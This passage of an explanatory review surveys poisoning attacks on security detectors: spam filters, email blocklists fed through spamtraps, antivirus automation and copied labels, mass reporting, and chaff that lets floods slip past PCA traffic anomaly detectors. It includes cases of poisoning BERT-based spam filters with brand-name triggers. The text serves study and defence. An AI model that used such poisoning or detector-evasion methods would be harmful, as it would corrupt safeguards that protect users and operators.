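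Nelson tested messages that harm the filter whichever label they receive. This "pseudospam", as the dissertation calls it, combines the headers of a real spam message with the text of a legitimate one, and some users may not think it offensive enough to report. When these messages entered the training data as legitimate, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter misclassified more than 80% of later spam with the same headers, up from about 10%. Labelling them correctly, as spam, did much less harm, but the share of ordinary spam that the filter missed or marked as doubtful still rose to nearly 15% as the number of attack messages grew. Nelson admits that this attack is less plausible than the others, because it depends on users mislabelling mail or failing to correct the filter.

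### Moving the thresholds

The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. If every score rose by the same amount, spam would still rank above legitimate mail, and the filter could recover by moving its two thresholds. Nelson and colleagues proposed the dynamic threshold defence for this purpose in the 2008 paper.

The defender splits the training data in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the other. For any possible threshold t, the defender then calculates

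g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

g is near 0 when t is low, because hardly any spam falls below t and much legitimate mail lies above it, and near 1 when t is high. The defender sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. For example, the lower threshold might have 10 spam messages below it and 190 legitimate ones above it. A looser version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

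In a preliminary test against dictionary attacks, the filter with the new thresholds labelled no legitimate mail as spam and only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also labelled almost all the spam as "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

A likely reason is that the scores do not all rise by the same amount. Spam already scores close to 1 and can rise only slightly, while legitimate mail with many rare words can rise almost to 1. In the ten-token example, the poisoned legitimate message reached 0.99. Once the scores of the two kinds of mail overlap near 1, no threshold can separate them.

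Moving the thresholds should help even less against a focused attack. The thresholds depend on how the filter scores mail in general, and a focused attack can make the filter reject one future legitimate message while barely changing most other scores.

### Did spammers ever do this?

The idea predates the experiment. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports a claim by the mail-security company Postini that good words in spam could cause false positives once users corrected the filter. Mason thought the dictionary attack closely resembled one in a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, and had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

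Nelson was less sure, and reproduced four messages that colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. One, with the subject "commodious delouse corpsman", consisted of unrelated rare words and advertised nothing. Such a message could be an attack on a filter, or the output of a spamming program that failed to insert its advertisement. Nelson found no sign of such mail on the scale needed to poison a large provider's filter.

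A large provider would be a difficult target. If it trained on a billion messages, a poisoning rate of 1% would require about ten million attack messages. A spammer who paid for them would also share the benefit with every other spammer, because once people switch off the filter, everyone's spam gets through. The focused attack makes more commercial sense, because the company that hides a rival's bid gets the contract, and the customer may run its own small filter. An outsider would also be much less likely to notice this attack, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened.

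### Later filters

*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on the same experiments, says that BogoFilter uses the same underlying algorithm as SpamBayes, as do the Thunderbird mail program's filter and the learning part of SpamAssassin. The filters differ mainly in how they split messages into tokens. The damage also depends on what else a filter uses to classify a message. SpamAssassin adds the learned score to points from hand-written rules, so poisoned word counts affect only part of the total.

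Newer filters often use language models, which take account of word order and context. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) reports that filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019, are susceptible to data poisoning. However, its poisoning test consisted of training the filters on one collection of messages and testing them on another, without planting any data. This shows that a filter does worse on unfamiliar mail, but not whether the SpamBayes result also holds for language models.

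*SpamDam* (2024) describes a BERT filter for text messages that learns from spam messages that people have posted on Twitter and Weibo, so an attacker can poison it by posting false examples. In the first test, the researchers added ordinary tweets labelled as spam. The false positive rate was 7.5% with no poison and 6.3% when 45% of the spam examples were fake. It rose to 26% only when half were fake. An attacker with a few hundred accounts could not come close to that share.

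This contrasts sharply with the SpamBayes result, but the two attacks differ. The fake examples were mislabeled tweets of only a few words each. The BERT filter also reads no more than 80 tokens of each message, so a 90,000-word message would lose nearly all its effect. This cap is in effect a much stricter version of the limit that Mason suggested. Neither study trained a language model on a dictionary attack split into short messages, so how such a model would respond is unknown.

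Targeted poisoning worked far better on the same filter. The researchers inserted a brand name, such as "google", into harmless tweets and added these to the training data labeled as spam. When the poisoned tweets made up 1% of the spam examples, the filter flagged up to 54% of other harmless tweets containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Above 15%, it flagged nearly all of them. As in SpamBayes, a word that rarely appeared in the legitimate examples was easy to turn into a sign of spam.

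The version most like the focused attack added the brand name to real spam, so the labels were correct. *SpamDam* reports high success for this version too, at poisoning rates of 5% or less, but the result is harder to interpret. The unpoisoned filter was trained on so little harmless text that it flagged 71% of the harmless messages in a test set made up largely of ordinary tweets. For the earlier test, the researchers used only tweets that the unpoisoned filter had passed, but they describe the tweets in this test only as randomly selected. If they did not screen these tweets, the filter would have flagged many of them without any poisoning.

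The researchers suggest screening reported spam for brand names before training on it. But real phishing messages often name a brand too, including one in their collection that poses as Lloyds, the British bank. A filter that never trained on such messages would be harder to poison into rejecting a bank's legitimate mail, but it would learn less about phishing that impersonates the bank.

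## Getting harmless senders, files and accounts labelled malicious

The attacker on SpamBayes had to teach the filter new scores for dozens of words to hide a rival's bid. Some security systems are easier to exploit because they treat a single kind of event as proof of malicious behaviour. An attacker who can make that event happen to someone innocent can get them blocked, sometimes within minutes.

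Email blocklists are a well-measured example. A blocklist is a published list of network addresses or domains that have apparently sent abuse. The receiving mail server looks up each message's sender and, if the sender is listed, can refuse the message and return a bounce. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *HADES Attack* (2025), searched 190 million bounces that Coremail, a large Chinese mail company, received over 15 months, and found 307,244 domains that used blocklists to reject mail. Over 90% of these domains used lists from Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on only one list.

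### Why mail to a trap counts as proof

Blocklist providers catch spammers largely with spamtraps, which are working email addresses that nobody uses for correspondence. The provider hides them from ordinary users. A spammer who gathers addresses in bulk will eventually write to one, while a legitimate sender has no reason to.

Suppose one in 10,000 addresses on a spammer's list is a trap. A million messages will then hit about 100 traps. A legitimate server might hit two in a million messages, because people mistype addresses. With these invented figures, a provider that blocklisted any server after ten hits would catch the spammer but not the legitimate server.

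The rule fails when an outsider can choose where an honest server sends its mail. A mail provider's server delivers whatever its customers write, and a shop's server sends newsletters to any address typed into a form. An attacker who knows of ten traps can add ten hits to the honest server's two. The traps accurately record that the server sent them mail, but not who wanted it sent there.

Li and colleagues describe several versions of this attack. A customer of a mail provider can send mail directly to spam traps, which harms the reputation of a server that many other customers share. An outsider can enter trap addresses in a website's newsletter or password-reset form, so that the website sends mail to them. An attacker can also send mail from an unrelated server and forge the victim's domain as the sender, which works if the blocklist doesn't check for forgery.

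### What happened to the test servers

The researchers attacked only their own servers and domains. Their messages contained nothing malicious and explained that they were part of an experiment. Even so, 14 of the 29 blocklist providers listed the servers, the fastest within three minutes and the slowest within 24 hours. Three messages to one trap were enough to get a server onto Spamhaus's list.

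Most of the listings lasted seven to 30 days. SpamCop, another provider, repeatedly listed and removed the test server over at most three days. One provider didn't remove entries automatically, so the researchers had to ask for removal.

Three providers, including Spamhaus, also listed forged domains, even though the messages failed the standard checks of a sender's identity. A victim can lose its website as well as its mail, because some registries, the organisations that run top-level domains such as .xyz and .online, appear to suspend domains for being on a blocklist. Li and colleagues followed about 220,000 new domains for a month and found 7,019 of them on blocklists. Under 11 top-level domains, the registries suspended more than half of the listed domains. Many of those domains may have been abusive, and the registries may have had their own evidence, so these figures don't measure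 how many innocent owners lost a domain.

The test servers were also new, with no history of good mail to offset the trap hits. A provider may keep an allowlist of well-known servers that it never blocks. To see how widely servers are protected this way, Li and colleagues monitored 50,987 servers that send mail for popular services and websites. Within two months, 77% had appeared on at least one blocklist, and 17% on Spamhaus's, so few of them are permanently immune. But a provider might still require more trap hits to list a busy server than a new one. The researchers couldn't check this, because providers keep their rules secret and testing other people's servers would have been unethical.

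An accident at Coremail suggests how messages to spam traps can affect a large sender. On 6 February 2023, its customers sent 1,690 messages to Spamhaus traps. That day, other servers rejected 476,108 Coremail messages because of Spamhaus listings, compared with a daily average of 18,847. The customers probably meant no harm, since mistyped addresses were the most common trap addresses in Coremail's logs. These figures cover only one day, and some of the listings may have had other causes, but an attacker could send 1,690 messages far more easily than half a million.

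Blocklist providers set their own rules, and not all of them use a trained model. If a fixed rule makes the decision, an attacker who submits false evidence hasn't, strictly speaking, poisoned a model. But the false listing can still corrupt a model later. If a spam filter takes its training labels from blocklist verdicts, it will learn to treat the victim's ordinary mail as spam.

### Repairs and who pays for them

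Checking the sender's identity would keep most forged domains off the lists. It wouldn't help a mail provider or a website whose own server sent the messages, because those messages would pass the check.

Li and colleagues also suggest reading a sample of the trapped mail before listing the sender. This should protect many websites, because a password-reset message looks nothing like an advertisement for pills. It would protect a mail provider less, because an attacker with an account there can send real spam. Another proposal is to list a sender only after it has hit several different traps. This would stop an attacker who knows of only one trap, and would avoid listing a sender over an occasional mistyped address, but it would also give real spammers more time before they are listed.

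Other proposals try to limit the harm from wrong listings. A list could name a domain together with a network address, so that one customer's listing wouldn't block everybody else on the same server. Providers could make early removal easier. Three of the 29 charge for it, up to $500. Receiving servers could consult several lists, although this protects a victim only if the lists don't all contain the same error, and the same method worked on 14 of them.

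The researchers reported the problem to all 14 providers, and five acknowledged it. SPFBL promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the attack but said cost made it hard to defend against. GBUdb and SURBL recognised the potential harm but said it did not affect them much. The other nine had not replied when the paper went to press.

The cost objection is understandable, since the blocklist provider would have to pay for reading samples, but a wrong listing mostly hurts the sender and the people waiting for the mail. Li and colleagues suspect that some providers see themselves as only supplying information and regard rejection as the receiving server's decision. But the receiving service often lacks the resources to build its own list.

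### Harmless files with suspicious fragments

Antivirus companies receive too many new files to examine by hand, so they automate most of the work. They also share files and verdicts, often through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans submitted files with dozens of companies' products. One company can then treat another's verdict as evidence that a file is malicious.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. According to *Last-minute paper* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), the summary of a conference talk by two Microsoft employees, the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The day before, somebody had fed Microsoft's systems hundreds of harmless files that contained fragments of Microsoft's and other companies' detection patterns.

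*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the slides for a talk by Batchelder and Jia (2013), describes how an attacker caused Microsoft's antivirus automation to flag harmless programs. A signature is a pattern that an antivirus product uses to recognise malware. The attacker added fragments of existing signatures to harmless programs, in a part of the file that holds data. Microsoft's automation classified the altered files as disguised malware and generated new signatures from their harmless code. The original programs contained the same code, so the new signatures also matched genuine copies on customers' computers.

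Between early March and mid-April, Microsoft found about 300 such files. From late April it received about 2,000 junk files, which seemed to test a different weakness. Some of Microsoft's signatures identified a file by its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. Different files can have the same checksum, so such a signature for a junk file would also flag any real program that shared its checksum. One junk file had the same checksum as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless game emulator, though Batchelder and Jia describe the result as only "almost" a false positive.

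The speakers thought the attacker was still looking for weaknesses, and they presented a deliberate attack on a chosen program as a future danger. A search of the previous three months found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. The talk is therefore strong evidence that altered files can cause false positives on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that anyone had used them against a particular software maker.

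Microsoft made its checksum signatures stricter and began detecting altered clean files automatically. It also stopped giving a file "credit" for other companies' detections, and wanted companies that share samples to state where the samples came from.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) had already applied this idea to systems that write signatures for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves across a network. Such a system looks for suspicious traffic, picks out a sequence of bytes that the suspicious messages share, and blocks anything containing it. In an allergy attack, an attacker sends worm-like traffic that includes a sequence from ordinary traffic. The system then blocks the ordinary traffic, much as an immune system can react to pollen.

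Defenders can test every new signature on a collection of normal traffic and discard any that match, but in a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok present two more advanced attacks that this check doesn't stop. Any such collection lacks pages that haven't been published yet, and it may lack pages that few people visit. Antivirus companies have the same problem with their collections of clean files. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company could never gather all the clean files in the world, and so it sometimes produced false positives.

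### How one wrong label spreads

A wrong label does more damage when other companies copy it. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes a test by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a deliberate false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it as malicious.

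Kaspersky then ran a larger test of its own. Reuters later reported that the company had created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal they were malicious, and that as many as 14 other companies flagged them within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20. The two accounts would both be correct if Kaspersky created 20 files, flagged only ten and kept the other ten for comparison.

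Dr.Web did something similar without planting a false verdict. According to Sharov, it sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did. Both companies had a grievance against copycats. Some products may have misclassified the files independently, because any of them might flag an oddly altered file, but it is harder to explain the growth over the following week that way.

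Larger studies support the suspicion that antivirus engines copy each other's labels. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines on VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files daily for over a year, and found that some groups of engines gave strongly correlated verdicts. A later paper, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), summarises the study's analysis of influence between engines as showing that label copying is widespread.

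Besides copying each other, antivirus products can also agree because they have the same owner or license the same scanning engine, as *ClarAVy* (2025) points out. The tool it describes combines antivirus verdicts to name malware families, and counts matching answers from related products as one vote.

Suppose each of 65 antivirus engines has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a file, and a company calls a file malicious when at least ten engines flag it. If the engines make mistakes independently, the chance that ten or more are wrong is about one in a billion. But if nine of them always copy a tenth, the chance is at least one in 100, and an attacker has to fool only the engine that the others copy.

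Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 50 treated a file as malicious if a single antivirus engine flagged it. A new detector trained on such labels can learn to repeat one company's mistake.

Harmless files can also be labelled malicious without an attacker. In *CSAM*, Ullrich (2014) describes a reader who uploaded a harmless desktop-management program to VirusTotal after one scanner flagged it. Fourteen of 50 other products flagged it too. After the upload, more companies started flagging the program, and the antivirus software in the reader's own organisation began to quarantine it.

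Product tests gave antivirus companies a reason to copy each other's detections, because a product that correctly ignores a harmless file loses a point if the test counts that file as malware. Two of the altered files that Microsoft found ended up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and David Harley of the rival company ESET agreed that copied mistakes seriously bias such tests. They recommended that testers use smaller sets of properly checked files and run them instead of only scanning them.

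Requiring scanners to agree before blocking anything can let malware through when they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on a registry of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of about 67,500 skills, but all three agreed on only 468. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose more than half its catalogue, and an attacker could get a harmless skill blocked by fooling just one scanner. If the registry blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would probably let through a lot of malware. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while another scanner, SkillSpector, raised warnings for only 7%.

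### Who sent the altered files?

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking rivals into flagging harmless files as malicious. The report, which iTnews published as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. The former employees said that the campaign had lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied its work. Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009 in a report that The Moscow Times ran as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In one, Eugene Kaspersky supposedly wrote of AVG: "More and more I get the desire to smack them with their falses." Another described a similar attack in China in 2002 and 2003 as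 successful. The emails did not confirm that anybody had attacked AVG.

Kaspersky Lab denied the accusations, saying that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives" and that such conduct was unethical, dishonest and illegal. In a second statement, it said that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations nonsense, published without evidence, and said that the company had itself been a victim. For several months in 2012, it received slightly altered copies of programs from Steam, Mail.ru and QQ, with malicious code placed where automatic systems would look for it, and stored them as malware. When the real developers released updates, the new versions resembled the stored files, so Kaspersky's products flagged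 them in November. Companies discussed the attacks at a closed meeting in 2013 and considered whether a rival vendor or a malware author was behind them, but reached no conclusion.

The published evidence doesn't settle the matter. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Kaspersky Lab declined to provide the altered files that it said it had received. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to Microsoft's printer incident. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, about four a year for four years, that ended in early 2013. These dates are consistent with the former employees' account, but also with any other attacker who was active then. An Avast executive had suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to have some fun. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, doubted the accusation and questioned its timing, when tension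 between Russia and the United States was growing.

### Mass reporting

People may be able to get an account or app penalised without any technical skill if enough of them complain. In 2017, a group of users from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein calls this one of the most egregious attempts to weaponise user feedback that Google's team saw that year, and also shows a black-market post about using Google to "take out" a competitor. These examples show that people attempt such attacks, but Bursztein does not say whether the ratings led either store to penalise the app, or how common such campaigns were.

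The number of fake reports an attacker needs depends on what the platform counts. Under the earlier rule that blocked a sender when 80% of votes were "spam", an attacker would need 400 fake "spam" votes to block a sender with 100 honest "not spam" votes. This protects senders fairly well, but only if satisfied people vote, and many platforms only offer a button for complaints.

If a platform suspends any account that receives 100 complaints, an attacker with 100 accounts can get anyone suspended, however popular they are. Suspending an account only when 1% of its viewers complain mainly protects accounts with large audiences. An attacker would need 10,000 complaints to suspend an account with a million viewers, but only five to suspend one with 500.

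Bursztein advises platforms to judge whether reports are authentic, and then combine them with other signals, before imposing any punishment. Checking the reporters is more useful here than it would be for blocklists, because a fake report makes a false claim, whereas a spamtrap correctly records the mail it receives. However, a real scam app stays in the store until the check is finished.

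## Extra traffic that widens what counts as normal

An attacker who sends extra traffic, called chaff, while an anomaly detector is learning its baseline can make the detector treat larger swings in traffic as normal. Researchers have measured this most carefully on a detector for denial-of-service floods, in which an attacker sends a victim so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. The provider whose network carries the flood to the victim wants to detect it on the way.

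### How the detector finds a flood

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot designed the detector in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004) for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. A flow is all the traffic that enters such a network at one node and leaves at another. Watching every flow for the sudden jump that signals a flood was too expensive for many providers. They could easily count the bytes on each link between two nodes, but a link carries many flows, and a jump in one can be nearly invisible in the total.

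The detector analyzes all the links together because a flood raises the traffic on every link along its path at once. It starts with a traffic matrix, which has one row for each time interval and one column for each link. For Abilene, a network that connected American universities, a week of five-minute counts gives 2,016 rows and 54 columns. Each row is a point in 54-dimensional space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these points spread out the most. It first subtracts each link's average. The first component is then the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

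‖Xv‖²

where X is the matrix after the subtraction. This quantity is proportional to the variance of the traffic along v. The second component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A few components go a long way, because traffic on most links follows the same daily rhythm. On networks with more than 40 links, Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance, and they kept four.

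The detector treats movement along the kept components as normal. For a new row of measurements y, with the averages μ, it calculates the residual

r = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(y − μ)‖²

The columns of P are the kept components, so PPᵀ(y − μ) is the part of the measurement they explain. The residual r is the squared length of the rest. If r exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Lakhina and colleagues calculated the threshold from the variance in the discarded directions, using a formula that assumes a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. At a confidence level of 99.9%, this threshold should produce one false alarm in 1,000 intervals, or about two a week on Abilene. In a week of traffic from the European network of the American provider Sprint, the detector caught all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 ordinary intervals.

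### A network with two links

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 9 on link A and 1 on link B. The detector keeps one component, which points along A because A varies more. This leaves only B's distance from its average. If the alarm goes off when that distance exceeds three standard deviations, or 3 units, a flood that adds 10 units to B is easy to detect.

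An attacker who plans to flood B can first send chaff along it:

| Variance that the chaff adds to B | B's total variance | Link the component follows | Flood on B needed to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | More than 3 units |
| 3 | 4 | A | More than 6 units |
| 7 | 8 | A | More than 8.5 units |
| 9 | 10 | B | No flood is large enough |

While the chaff adds less than 8 to B's variance, the component still points along A, but the chaff already helps the attacker because larger swings on B during training raise the alarm limit. Once the chaff adds more than 8, B varies more than A and the component turns to B. The detector then treats any movement along B as normal, so a later flood on B leaves no residual, however big it is.

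A flood on A would have left no residual even before the chaff. Floods are generally harder to detect in flows that already vary a lot, as Lakhina and colleagues point out. When Nelson examined the detector on clean Abilene data, it was very vulnerable on two of the 144 flows, both between Chicago and Los Angeles. On almost all the others, each unit of flood traffic typically lengthened the residual by at least one unit. Without chaff, an attacker would need a target that happened to lie on one of the weak flows, but chaff lets the attacker choose which flow to weaken.

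On a real network, the components usually rotate gradually instead of flipping. A flow on Abilene crosses 4.5 links on average and shares them with other flows, so chaff on one flow is only one source of variation in the traffic on those links.

### The Abilene experiments

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested the attack on recorded traffic from the Abilene network, which had 12 nodes and 54 links. Thirty of the links were the network's 15 connections counted in both directions. The other 24 were two per node, one for traffic entering the network and one for traffic leaving it.

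The simulated attacker controls a router, or some customers' computers, at one node. This attacker can add traffic there but can't delay or remove anyone else's, and can't falsify the provider's counts.

Nelson's dissertation describes the experiments, which the team also published in 2009, more fully. The researchers trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004, with chaff added, and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood in every flow in every five-minute interval, or about 290,000 floods in each experiment. Each flood set its flow to 1.5 times the level that Lakhina and colleagues had used to define a large anomaly on Abilene. The team chose these two weeks because the unpoisoned detector performed best on them, missing the fewest floods.

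Rubinstein and colleagues found that the detector missed 4% of the floods without chaff, 8% when chaff increased traffic on the attacked links by an average of 4%, and 24% when the increase was 10%. Nelson later reported a slightly larger rise, from 3.67% without chaff to 28% with a 10% increase in traffic.

These percentages make the attack look easier than it is, because they compare the chaff with all the traffic on a link. If a link carries ten equal flows, an attacker who adds 10% to the link's total through one flow doubles the traffic in that flow. Anyone monitoring that flow would probably notice, but the provider doesn't monitor individual flows, which is why it uses this detector.

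Keeping more components didn't protect the detector. Each extra component is another direction in which the detector ignores changes in traffic. In the two-link network, a detector that kept both components would never raise an alarm.

Changing the alarm threshold didn't help the poisoned detector either. Nelson tried every threshold and compared the share of floods detected with the share of ordinary intervals flagged. With 20% chaff, the detector was already close to random guessing at any threshold. The false positive rates are estimates, since nobody knows for certain which moments in the Abilene recordings were normal. The team counted an interval as normal for a flow if its traffic was close to a smoothed forecast.

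### Random chaff and chaff that follows the traffic

Chaff at a constant rate would raise a link's average without changing its variance, so the attacker needs traffic that goes up and down. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of sending it. The random method tosses a coin in each interval and adds either a fixed amount or nothing. The other, called Add-More-If-Bigger, follows the existing traffic. In the version that Nelson describes, the amount of chaff is

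c = (max{0, x − α})^θ

Here x is the current traffic on the link where the attacker enters the network, α is usually the average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. The attacker adds nothing in quiet intervals and adds the most when the link is busiest.

The two-link network shows why this timing helps. Suppose that traffic on B is always one unit above or one unit below its average, equally often, which gives it a variance of 1. If the attacker adds chaff of size s in a random half of the intervals, the variance rises by s²/4. To raise the variance above 9, s has to be above 5.7, an average of about 2.8 units per interval. If the attacker instead sends chaff only in the busy intervals, the gap between quiet and busy grows from 2 to 2 + s, and the variance becomes (1 + s/2)². This exceeds 9 once s is above 4, an average of 2 units per interval, which is 29% less chaff than with random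 timing.

In the Abilene tests, chaff that rose and fell with the traffic also made the detector miss more floods than random chaff did. An attacker needs to know the current traffic on only one link to add this kind of chaff, and would be able to see it from a compromised router.

Nelson also simulated an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. With a 10% increase in traffic, this attacker got 38% of floods past the detector, compared with 28% for the attacker who saw only one link. With a 30% increase, about 90% of floods got past, although that much extra traffic might well expose the attack.

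Nelson calculated an approximately optimal plan for the perfectly informed attacker, and it placed all the chaff on the links of the flow that the attacker meant to flood, although this attacker could have put chaff on some other large flow that dominates the components. A realistic attacker who can reach only the target flow is therefore at little disadvantage. The calculation relies on a simplified traffic model that, as Nelson acknowledges, doesn't hold in practice.

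### Raising the chaff slowly

The attacker had to increase traffic on the attacked links by about 18% to get half of all floods past the detector after a single week of chaff, and a provider might notice such a jump. An attacker who can plan ahead for an event such as an election or the Super Bowl can avoid the jump by poisoning the detector slowly.

The detector in these tests retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any intervals that had set off an alarm. The attacker began with a little chaff and sent more each week. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. With 15% growth, it missed more than 70%.

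Discarding suspicious intervals barely slowed the attack. With weekly growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, the detector threw out only about 5% of the chaff. With 15% growth, it threw out much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same low level within about a month because the poisoned baseline had come to include most of the chaff.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes slow poisoning as a way to use much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer attack. The saving is less clear in the 5% example, because three increases of 5% compound to nearly 16%, which isn't far below the sudden increase of 18%. The main benefit there seems to be avoiding the sudden jump.

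The figures for slow poisoning come from simulated traffic whose weekly pattern never changes. The team had about six months of Abilene recordings, but the traffic changed so much that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attack. Nelson reasonably argues that unchanging traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so real networks should be vulnerable too, but we can't tell from these results how many weeks the attack would take on a real network. A provider whose traffic behaved like Abilene's might also have stopped using the detector before anyone tried to poison it.

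### A spread based on the median

PCA is easy to poison because variance squares each measurement's distance from the average, so a few extreme intervals can outweigh all the others. The team's defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |x − median(x)|

The seven traffic counts 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 have a variance of 4 and a MAD of 2. If chaff turns the 13 into 63, the variance jumps to 353. The MAD stays at 2, because the median is still 10 and the median distance from it hasn't changed. Attackers would have to change four of the seven counts to push the MAD as high as they like. For large amounts of data, the limit is half of the measurements, and no measure of spread can tolerate more.

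ANTIDOTE looks for the directions in which the MAD is largest. PCA can calculate its components directly, but these directions generally can't be calculated efficiently, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, a search algorithm published by Croux and colleagues in 2007. The search starts with the direction of one link and tries a range of angles between it and each of the other links in turn. It keeps whichever angle gives the largest MAD, then repeats the process with a narrower range. After finding one component, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next. ANTIDOTE also measures distances from a multidimensional median, because chaff could shift an average towards the attacker's flow.

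Chaff can also raise the alarm threshold, as in the second and third rows of the table, so fixing the components isn't enough. On Abilene, the residuals also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. With ANTIDOTE's components, the original formula set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic.

ANTIDOTE instead uses a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. Its threshold is

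c + kb

where c is the median of the residuals, b is a fixed multiple of their MAD, and k depends only on the false positive rate that the operator accepts. For a rate of one in 1,000, a Laplace threshold is 4.4 standard deviations above the centre, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution. Since c and b both come from medians, a few extreme intervals can hardly move the threshold.

With chaff that followed the traffic, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA, whatever the amount of chaff. Where PCA missed 28% of floods, ANTIDOTE therefore missed about 14%, still nearly four times the rate for the unpoisoned PCA detector. Across all possible thresholds, however, ANTIDOTE remained close to ideal with 10% chaff, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught many of the floods it missed.

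ANTIDOTE did especially well against slow poisoning. After ten weeks of 2% growth, PCA missed more than half of the floods, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than a fifth. With faster growth, the chaff became more extreme and ANTIDOTE discarded more of it before retraining, so the share of floods ANTIDOTE missed peaked after a few weeks and then fell.

The chaff planned by the perfectly informed attacker did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE. Random chaff kept its effect, which was small to begin with. Nelson explains that random chaff splits the measurements into two groups of roughly equal size, which makes it hard for a detector of this kind to identify the original traffic. It also affects about half of the intervals, the point at which a median becomes unreliable.

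One reason to be cautious about the results is that the team designed its cleverest attacks to beat PCA rather than ANTIDOTE. Nelson leaves open what the best attack on ANTIDOTE would be, but thinks any attack is unlikely to ruin it completely. An attacker who knew that ANTIDOTE uses medians would probably send less chaff at a time but in more intervals.

With no chaff, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA at telling floods from ordinary traffic, though the difference was insignificant. Its search also takes more computing, but this should be manageable for a network like Abilene. With ten rounds of searching and 11 angles per link, finding four components would mean testing about 24,000 directions, which an ordinary computer could probably do in seconds.

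A median also ignores legitimate activity that takes up only a small part of the week. Suppose a university starts sending its backups across the network for two hours every night. Those hours make up a twelfth of the measurements, so a median-based detector might keep flagging the backups long after PCA had accepted them as normal.

### Newer detectors

Researchers still use the PCA residual. *Evaluating the Potential of Quantum Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares three intrusion detectors based on PCA and calls the residual method widely used. *Efficient Personalized Federated PCA with Manifold Optimization for IoT Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies it to internet-connected devices, where many gateways contribute to a shared model, and acknowledges that traditional PCA handles malicious outliers poorly. These papers don't show how many network providers run such a detector.

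*SubspaceAD* (2026) applies the same method to images, using the residual to find anomalies and keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance. It learns from only a few normal images, which a person could check by eye, whereas nobody could check 2,016 rows of traffic counts that way every week.

Many newer detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each measurement and then tries to reconstruct it, with the reconstruction error serving as the residual. The simplest kind, a linear autoencoder, learns the same set of directions as PCA, so chaff should be able to widen its baseline in much the same way. According to *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), network intrusion detectors that learn only from normal traffic generally assume that their training data is clean. That is risky when the data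 comes from routers already in use, and the paper cites earlier work in which anomalies in the training data made detection worse.

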